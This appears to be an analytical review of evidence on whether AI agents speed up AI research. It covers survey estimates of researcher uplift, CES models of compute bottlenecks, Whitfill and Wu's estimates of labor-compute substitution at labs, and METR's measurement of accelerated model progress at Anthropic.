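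Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold uplift is very unlikely. By his formula, it would speed up overall AI progress about 1.75-fold. He says that if he believed in a fourfold uplift, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3. His own low-confidence guess is an uplift of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believes well-informed people at Anthropic would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

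His main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. The system card didn't include the question people were asked or how long they spent answering it. "Four times as productive" might mean that AI has the same effect as everyone working four times as fast, that the company gets as much done as it would with four times the staff, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The last could be true even if much of that work had little value.

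Anthropic explained in its June post that the question was about output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless, which should exclude most of the tools they built only because agents made them easy. This makes the answer harder to dismiss but also less plausible. The speed-up on old tasks is normally smaller than the gain in value, so if respondents had answered exactly that question, and correctly, the true uplift could be even more than fourfold. It seems more likely that many of them were thinking of how fast they had been coding recently.

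Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or 40 if the observed uplift is 4. Redwood Research contrasts this with Greenblatt's estimate of about 5 and an estimate of about 8 from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Greenblatt's formula gives 40 only if the exponent on labor is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value he considers plausible. Anthropic may have a reason to think extra labor adds so little, but it hasn't published the model behind its estimate. Greenblatt suggests that the survey may mostly reflect people's general impressions, in which case a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller true uplift.

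Under Cobb-Douglas with β at 0.5, the 1.55 uplift he guesses would require only 2.4 times as much useful code. If both this and the eightfold figure are right, about 70% of the code Anthropic now merges must be padding or of no use to research. Rush's suggestion implies nearly the same share.

Anthropic had used a staff survey before, in its February 2026 risk report, to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D was very low. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that the report did not account for the chance that AI could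 speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

METR recommended a bigger sample, finer answer options and different framing. A bigger sample would help less than the other two if respondents share the same misconceptions, because it would only measure those misconceptions more precisely. Greenblatt would rather have answers from a few employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about them in detail than from a representative sample. But people with a strong interest in forecasting AI may already have firm views about how fast it is progressing, and their answers could reflect those views as much as their own work.

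## How far can extra labor go if compute is fixed?

Greenblatt's rule sets no limit on how much extra labor can speed up research. It raises labor to the power 0.55, so with research compute unchanged, about 4,300 times as much labor would make a lab's research 100 times as fast. No lab could hire that many people, but one that runs copies of an artificial researcher might eventually have that much labor. Skeptics think no amount of labor would produce that speedup with fixed compute, because new ideas need testing and the tests need chips.

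Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the skeptics' case well, though Davidson disagrees with it. The skeptics argue that careful planning gets more out of each chip, but that once a lab plans its experiments about as well as anyone could, extra planners add nothing. Progress would then slow, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further idea takes more experiments.

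### The ceiling

The cap that a CES function puts on output when ρ is below 0 comes from its compute term. Suppose labor and compute both start at 1 and only labor grows. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labor term αL^ρ vanishes as L grows and only the compute term is left:

Maximum pace = (1−α)^(1/ρ)

The result is a multiple of the lab's starting pace. The table sets α at 0.5.

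| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | No limit |

The value of ρ makes little difference when the increase in labor is small. With a researcher uplift of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, research would go 1.4 times as fast at ρ = −1 and 1.6 times as fast at ρ = 0. So the dispute over compute bottlenecks has little bearing on how much agents helped labs in 2026, but it matters a great deal for a lab with thousands of times as much labor.

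Most of the debate is about ρ, but α can matter just as much. At the starting point, 1% more labor raises output by α%, so α corresponds to the exponent on labor in Greenblatt's rule. Over the range he considers plausible, 0.3 to 0.7, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 rises from 2.4 to 20. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of labs' research spending. In a competitive market, that would put α at about a third and the ceiling at the same ρ at 2.8.

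### Evidence from factories

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, as Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* acknowledges, so it looks at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cites US manufacturing, where *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital of about 0.7. Epoch AI argues that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

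An elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43, so when α is 0.5, efficiency can improve at most 5 times as fast as normal. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a limit of about 6. He isn't sure where Epoch's "less than tenfold" comes from. It doesn't follow from this limit alone, which applies to how fast efficiency improves, not how far. If efficiency normally triples every year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. A lab going five times as fast would get there in about five months, unless ideas got harder to find very quickly.

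In the final version of the manufacturing study, Oberfield and Raval (2021) put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 and found a slight decline since 1970. Those values suggest a tighter bottleneck, with ceilings between 2 and 5.

Probably none of these numbers carries over to AI research. Oberfield and Raval built up their estimate from data on individual plants, and part of it reflects production moving between plants that use different mixes of workers and machines. A lab can move resources between projects, but there is no reason to expect the same response. Even within manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity was substantially higher in less-developed countries.

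The study also deals with modest changes. According to Davidson, economists often estimate ρ from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while a lab with a million artificial researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. He has heard of estimates from −1.2 to −0.15 for different parts of the economy, which give ceilings from about 2 to 100, a range too wide to be much use to a lab.

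Of the software fields Epoch AI has examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch notes, it doesn't show how far thinking could replace them. Epoch also points out that researchers in many fields have automated much of their programming without dramatically accelerating their research. This is decent evidence that research tasks are complements, though it is more about how different kinds of labor combine than about how labor combines with compute.

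### Better and smaller experiments

Davidson thinks a sudden surplus of clever workers would help an AI lab far more than a washing-machine factory, because the lab could use them to design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make its code more efficient and test ideas on smaller models.

He also argues that the skeptics are wrong to treat the number of experiments as fixed, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab learns to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. If better algorithms doubled both the number of artificial researchers and the number of experiments, output would double at any value of ρ, and compute wouldn't be a bottleneck in the way the ceiling implies.

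Some of these savings will run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency today, better code can at most double their efficiency. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

A skeptic might also argue that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count. Each might use 1% of a lab's compute, so the lab could run only 100 at once. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but near-frontier experiments may still be important, because research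 labor grew a lot in the same years and may have made up for the shortage.

Past advances in algorithms give some support to the view that extra labor can't go far without more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. But the researchers who made those advances had growing amounts of compute and little reason to look for methods that didn't need it. A lab with plenty of labor and few chips would look much harder for such methods.

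### More, faster and smarter researchers

Adding researchers is the least effective way to add labor. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is mostly worthless, whereas two factories produce twice as many cars as one. Dividing up the work avoids this duplication only while there are separate pieces to assign.

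Faster researchers don't have this problem, because each can build on the last result, but they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and coding and then a two-day training run. Researchers who work 30 times as fast finish their part in four hours, but the project still takes two days and four hours, so it goes only 3.2 times as fast. Spreading the run over more chips would shorten it but leave fewer chips for other experiments.

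Smarter researchers might need fewer runs. Davidson notes that economic estimates of ρ don't cover this, because they are based on the number of workers and not on how good the workers are. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was sixfold. If the researchers were assuming fixed compute, better judgement alone would take a lab past the 5.7-fold ceiling implied by ρ = −0.4 and equal weights.

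The survey is tiny and the answers are guesses, but they suggest that the kind of labor agents provide matters at least as much as the amount. Judgement was the most widespread weakness of agents in 2026, so a lab that added thousands of them would mostly gain more workers and faster ones, and those kinds of extra labor run into bottlenecks soonest.

### Time to reorganize

Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. A firm that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well with its existing machines and methods, so output barely rises at first. Over the years it finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs, and ρ ends up near 0. A lab might adapt the same way, but Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to do so in days or weeks.

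The general argument is convincing, but its timeline is less so. To learn which small experiments predict the results of large ones, a lab has to run both and compare them. Reorganizing AI research therefore uses some of the scarce compute it is meant to save, and it can't happen faster than the large runs finish.

Davidson also gives a toy example to show that the ceiling can't hold in the extreme. With unlimited AI researchers, a lab could run experiments by having them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He knows this isn't practical. Agents also run on chips, and reasoning through the arithmetic would take vastly more computing power than running the experiment directly.

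He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, an estimate that depends heavily on his view of how fast research could go with unlimited labor. He finds a maximum below 10 times the current pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With α at 0.5, a maximum of about 30 times implies a ρ of −0.2. Using his range as evidence for a high maximum would therefore be circular. The evidence for a high maximum is his list of ways to save compute and his conversations with AI researchers about them.

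The ceiling also depends on α. With α at 0.3, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 6, and a ceiling of 30 would require a ρ of about −0.1.

Davidson thinks that even at ρ = −0.2, fixed compute wouldn't make much difference until labor had grown about 100,000 times. That threshold seems too high, because with only 1,000 times the labor, research goes 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, a big difference for anyone preparing for the results.

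### Would chips barely beat an abacus?

The CES function treats labor and compute alike, so the ceiling applies to compute as well. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, a lab that had today's researchers but only a person with an abacus for compute would do research at most 5.7 times as fast if it were given unlimited computing power. That result is absurd, since a modern AI chip does around 10^15 operations a second.

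The mistake, though, is setting α at 0.5, which assumes that an extra 1% of labor and an extra 1% of compute are equally useful at the starting point. This is roughly right for a lab that spends a lot on both, but wrong for a lab with only an abacus, where more researchers would be useless. We can instead fit the function to a lab today and then cut its compute by a factor of 10^16, which is about the gap between a chip and an abacus. The same CES function then implies that the lab's research would be about 2 × 10^15 times slower with an abacus than with chips.

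The history of AI is a harder test because the change in compute really happened. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimates that compute for machine learning research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom, and 2025. Suppose research labor grew 1,000-fold over the same period, and labor and compute matter equally today. With ρ at −0.4, compute would have been such a bottleneck in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1.5%, which is hard to believe.

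Someone who believes in strong bottlenecks can defend the function by replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. This number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude, because the largest training runs have grown too, so a low ρ no longer conflicts with the history. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one commenter doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have been enough to develop reasoning models. Another reply is that a lab could aim for a smaller final training run and do many experiments close to that size. Using 1,000 times less training compute would set the lab back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worth it if research went fast enough.

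The post itself compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median of a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab after fast hiring | The world's 100 best |

The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements, and that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp. If losing labor would hurt labs badly, it would be a strange coincidence for extra labor to stop helping right at their current level. But a CES function with ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5 implies something close to this. Under that function, counting only person-years, SlowCorp would be 57 times less productive than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only 5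 times more productive.

This may not be a coincidence. The post gives the example of a wheat farm, where losing most of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times more would hardly help. Farmers who pay for both land and water end up with no great surplus of either, and labs may do the same with researchers and chips. One reason the post gives for doubting that this matters much is that labs can't buy researchers who think 50 times as fast at any price. The doubt seems justified for researchers' speed and quality, where nothing has pushed labs towards a balance, but less so for their number.

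The abacus objection is valid against careless use of the ceiling formula, and its historical version rules out a constant, strongly negative ρ for raw compute over many orders of magnitude. The CES function could still hold for a tenfold change in labor, or for near-frontier experiments.

### When ideas build on each other

A CES function describes how labor and compute combine at one moment and leaves out what happens to the ideas they produce. Another kind of model, which also goes back to Charles Jones, follows the stock of ideas over time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

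(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, the left side is its growth rate, and E is research effort. λ sets how much extra effort immediately speeds up progress, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant. Epoch AI warns that if effort means only thinking, the model is too optimistic about automated research because it leaves out experiments.

To include them, effort can depend on both labor and compute, with better software making each more effective:

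E = (A^u × L)^α × (A^v × K)^(1−α)

The exponent u measures how much more efficient software improves AI researchers, and v measures how much it increases the experimental work each chip can do. Suppose α is 0.5, u is 1, and software becomes ten times as efficient while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort rises tenfold if v is also 1, but only 3.2-fold if v is 0, because experiments then have to grow with frontier models.

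People disagree about the value of v, which nobody has measured. Davidson expects it to be well above 0, while someone who thinks only near-frontier experiments count expects it to be close to 0. The model can also use a CES function for E, so it doesn't really compete with the CES approach. If ρ is negative, there is still a ceiling at any one moment, but it rises as software improves unless v is 0. Whether progress could then sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

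Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard version of this kind of model puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it implausibly predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. They also show that compute can hold research back a lot even without a ceiling on progress. If research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function with two-thirds of the weight on compute, then with compute fixed, a thousand times as much labor produces only ten times as much effort.

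At the opposite extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only experimental compute drives progress in algorithms, so replacing every researcher with a thousand agents would not speed it up. In their model, halving compute growth would also halve the growth of AI's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they forecast that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend.

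The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is contestable, and their data can't test it. They found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute within two families of AI models, but this doesn't show whether extra researchers would have produced better algorithms. They also show that adding human labor to their forecasting model doesn't change the forecast if labor and compute slow down together. With agents, labor might not slow down when compute does, because a lab can get more work from the same chips as its software improves.

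### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labor. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) summarizes their answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times.

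| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take instead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10× |

Most of the researchers said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. None expected anything close to a 900-fold speed-up, but all expected progress to be at least somewhat faster. Researcher 4 expected the next three years of progress to go ten times as fast, with smaller gains after that, while researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

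With α at 0.5 and 900 times the labor, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07. The five researchers' estimates therefore span nearly the whole disputed range, from below the manufacturing estimate to well inside Davidson's preferred range. The conversion is rough because the copies were faster as well as more numerous.

The interviews did not test fixed compute either. In their scenario, the companies' compute kept growing at its recent rate, and the companies got extra chips to run the copies. The interviewees' answers would presumably have been lower with a fixed number of chips. A broader sample might also have given lower answers, because Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* also lets compute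 keep growing. It gives a 3.3-fold speed-up in software progress, based on his own quick guesses and assuming no self-sustaining acceleration.

The researchers disagreed most about how much compute a lab could save. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while researcher 3 thought that part would become ten times as fast. Several noted that coding takes up most of the time in small experiments, so agents should help with those most. But one warned that some techniques work only in large models, and that training from human feedback, which works on GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2. A lab that tested its ideas only on small models could therefore have rejected it.

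## What do labs' spending choices say about swapping labor for compute?

The researchers in those interviews had to imagine how a lab would use 900 times as much labor. Labs have already faced a milder version of this choice, because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers after the early 2010s. Whitfill and Wu used this change to make the first estimate of σ for AI research itself, based on how much compute four labs used per employee.

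Estimates based on labs' spending choices differ depending on a single assumption about how large experiments have to be. Under one version of the assumption, research labor and research compute are strong substitutes. Under the other, they are close to perfect complements, so adding labor would soon stop increasing research output if compute stayed fixed.

### Inferring σ from prices

Suppose a lab wants to do a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible. A researcher costs w a year and a unit of compute costs r, so the lab spends wL + rK. As before, it has the best mix when an extra dollar would add the same amount of research whichever input it bought. With the CES function, this happens when

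w/r = [α/(1−α)] × (K/L)^(1−ρ)

Since 1−ρ equals 1/σ, raising both sides to the power σ and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

So σ is the slope of the line that relates the two logarithms. Here is an invented lab with 1,000 researchers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $30 | $18 |
| Research compute per researcher | 10,000 units | 40,000 units |
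| Compute in the largest training run | 5 million units | 20 million units |

Researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, and the lab gave each of them four times as much compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore ln 4 / ln 2, or 2. Compute rose from half to two-thirds of the lab's research spending. If the lab had raised compute per researcher only 1.41-fold, σ would be 0.5, and compute's share of spending would have fallen to 41%.

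With only two years of data, any other change between those years would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore fit the line to data from several labs over many years and give each lab its own constant to allow for lasting differences between them.

### Where the numbers come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Stopping there lets Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research, though they consider this borderline for 2024. They have 27 observations, one per lab per year. (The periods they list add up to only 25.)

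Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from product and operations staff. That isn't a problem if the proportions stayed constant, but this seems unlikely at OpenAI, which became a consumer business during the period.

The wage figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 are total staff costs from the financial statements divided by headcount. The other wages were estimated from job postings, salary websites and news reports, using the salary of a mid-level research scientist and assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The compute prices are rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using, converted into computing operations per dollar.

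They had no direct data on research compute, so they added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each lab's notable models, reused the previous year's figure when a lab released no major model, and took a third of the result. The one-third ratio comes from the press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, and they applied it to every lab in every year.

This method seems to miss most of the compute. It implies that OpenAI's research in 2023 and 2024 used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, worth roughly $30 million at rental prices, but OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill responds that undercounting by a constant factor changes only the constant in the equation. That is right, but an undercount that grew or shrank as prices changed would bias σ.

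### One assumption, two answers

When they use research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This version takes no account of how large the labs' models have become. A lab that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments to improve them, so they also try a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K/T

T is the lab's training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. An experiment now costs rT/x, and minimizing costs as before gives

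ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs use labor and compute in fixed proportions.

The invented lab shows how the same behavior can lead to both answers. A full-size experiment cost it $150 million in the first year and $360 million in the second, because its largest training run grew faster than compute got cheaper. The price of an experiment relative to a researcher doubled. In both years the lab could afford two experiments for its 1,000 researchers, so it didn't cut back, and σ is 0. The lab responds strongly to a fall in price when we measure raw compute, but doesn't respond to a rise in price when we measure frontier experiments.

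In the real data, too, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
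| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

If researchers get better at using compute, a lab may pay them more and also give them more compute, which would look like substitution even if it wasn't. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore use only the part of the price change that can be explained by the general level of skilled wages in the lab's area, which affects what the lab has to pay but probably not how it does research.

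The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every case, which overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls below 1, making labor and compute mild complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether they are substitutes or complements. The frontier-experiments results look more stable, but they all depend on the same guess about research compute.

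The standard errors are probably too small as well, because the usual method for calculating them is unreliable with only four labs. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in the data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The main estimates would still be on opposite sides of 1.

### The problem with the one-third ratio

If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The frontier-experiments estimate then depends only on how headcounts changed as prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

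If the invented lab had actually only doubled its research compute per researcher, to 20,000 units, it would have cut its full-size experiments from two to one, and σ would be 1 in both versions. A modest error in the research compute figure could therefore explain the whole disagreement.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. Across the three companies, the rest of the R&D compute, including experiments and generating training data, cost between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much as the final runs.

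Changes in the ratio affect σ, but its level doesn't. The ratio varies almost threefold between companies, so it has probably also changed within them over a decade. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, so their figures can't show whether it rose or fell.

### How large do experiments have to be?

The frontier-experiments version assumes that x is constant, so the smallest useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest models. If labs got better at learning from small runs, and x rose as fast as T, the smallest useful experiment would stay the same size and the raw-compute version would be right.

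The truth could easily be in between, but that wouldn't necessarily put σ in between. Suppose the invented lab's useful experiments doubled in size while its largest training run grew fourfold. The price of an experiment would then have risen by 20%, the same as the price of a researcher. The lab would have doubled its experiments per researcher with no change in relative prices, which no value of σ can explain.

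Developers do learn from small runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that tests every change to its pretraining method on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The team accepts a change if it reliably saves compute at each size without making training unstable or hurting results on other tests. The small models must also be trained under the same shortage of data as the final one, or the team could adopt a method that works only with plenty of fresh data. This approach avoids a full-size run for each idea, but the largest test models may have to grow with the final model.

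*Predictable Scaling* (2026) gives a rare figure for the savings. It describes a system that uses small versions of recommendation models, which choose what to show users, to predict how changes will work at full size. The small versions ranked the changes correctly with 79–88% less compute, a roughly five- to eightfold reduction per test. That is useful but far from a thousandfold, and it may not carry over to language models. The paper also doesn't show whether x rises over time.

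*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers can already use small runs, with care, to study model design. Small runs seem less reliable for choosing training data, where there may be no simple measure that predicts how a large model will perform.

Small-scale experiments may also miss the biggest advances. In the University of Chicago tests that Epoch AI published, three techniques that work at any scale together cut a small language model's compute by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale but by much less in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, though labs with growing compute had little reason to look for small-scale methods.

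Given this evidence, both of Whitfill and Wu's versions look too extreme. Labs can test many routine changes well below full size, but they probably can't keep their experiments the same size while their models grow by orders of magnitude.

### Do labs pay the prices in the data?

The method also assumes that labs minimize their costs at the prices in the data. If Greenblatt's exponents are right, OpenAI didn't do so in 2024, unless labor cost it more than it spent on salaries.

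Salaries don't include pay in shares. This omission wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if salary had stayed a constant fraction of total pay, whether 30% or 40%. But AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which have become far more valuable since the 2010s, so total pay has probably risen faster than salaries. Hiring quickly also adds costs, which probably mattered most at OpenAI and Anthropic after 2021. If the full cost of a researcher at the invented lab had risen 2.4-fold instead of 1.2-fold, the raw-compute σ would be 1 instead of 2.

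The price labs pay for compute may also have fallen faster than rental rates. Labs got some compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and large buyers may get discounts. If these terms improved over time, the raw-compute estimate is again too high.

Another objection is that labs buy compute to serve customers or to stockpile it for automated research later. The study's method weakens this objection because it infers compute from the models labs trained, which excludes idle chips. But if a lab trained a large model mainly to earn revenue, the study still counts a third of that model's training compute as extra research compute.

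Whitfill accepts that costs may not rise in proportion to the number of people or chips, and that this would bias the estimate of σ. He suggests controlling for the previous year's headcount, which might capture some of the cost of growing quickly. He would also need data on the discounts chip buyers get.

He also accepts the objection that the raw-compute estimate is wrong if better software lets each chip do more research. If software efficiency had doubled every eight months, effective compute per researcher at the invented lab would have risen 11.3-fold, researchers would have become 5.7 times as expensive relative to effective compute, and σ would be 1.4 instead of 2. The frontier-experiments estimate wouldn't change, provided that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and final training runs at the same rate.

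Most of these corrections would lower the raw-compute estimate, so the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is probably below 2.58. The effect of these corrections on the frontier-experiments estimate is much less clear.

Better price data wouldn't help estimate how well faster or smarter labor, as opposed to more labor, replaces compute. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that labs can't buy researchers who think 50 times as fast, so we can't learn from their spending how well speed replaces compute. Whitfill agrees that the study leaves this out by treating all labor as identical. A low σ for headcount would therefore be a decent guide to the gains from thousands of extra agents of ordinary ability, but a poor guide to the gains from exceptional ones.

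### Has anyone settled it since?

No later estimate resolves the split. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 results inconclusive and said it was still unclear whether labs need more research compute as their training runs grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describe the evidence as mixed and want more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research compute could be a strong complement to labor but leaves it out of its model.

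An experiment would avoid most of the problems with historical data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab randomly vary how much labor and research compute its teams get, and that it could save money by using agents as the labor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

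The easiest of Cunningham and colleagues' suggestions to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers would have to answer very precisely, because the expected answers differ little across values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If labor and compute matter equally and doubling both doubles progress, doubling only the researchers would raise progress 1.33-fold when σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold when it is 1, and 1.46-fold when it is 2. With ten times the researchers, the increases would be much easier to tell apart, at 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold, but no manager has experience of such a change.

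Repeating the original study with newer data would cover much larger changes in spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But AI now does some of the research, so wages and headcounts would leave out much of the labor.

Agents could make σ easier to estimate because economists would not need pay data. Agents run on the same chips as experiments, so cheaper chips reduce the cost of both and leave their relative price unchanged. The relative price changes when better software lets a chip do more agent work. If a lab recorded how it divided its chips between agents and experiments as the software improved, economists could estimate σ from those records.

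## Has AI research sped up, and is AI the cause?

Hours, code and spending measure how much work goes into research. Another way to tell whether a lab has sped up is to check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI is the main reason.

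The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, though it comes from one lab. The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is harder to judge, because Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the published version. AI's share of the speed-up depends on whether to count the extra chips a lab buys when its researchers become more productive.

### What METR measured

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 staff interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR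 didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index estimates both each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. On a graph of scores over time, steady progress appears as a straight line and acceleration as an upward bend.

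METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

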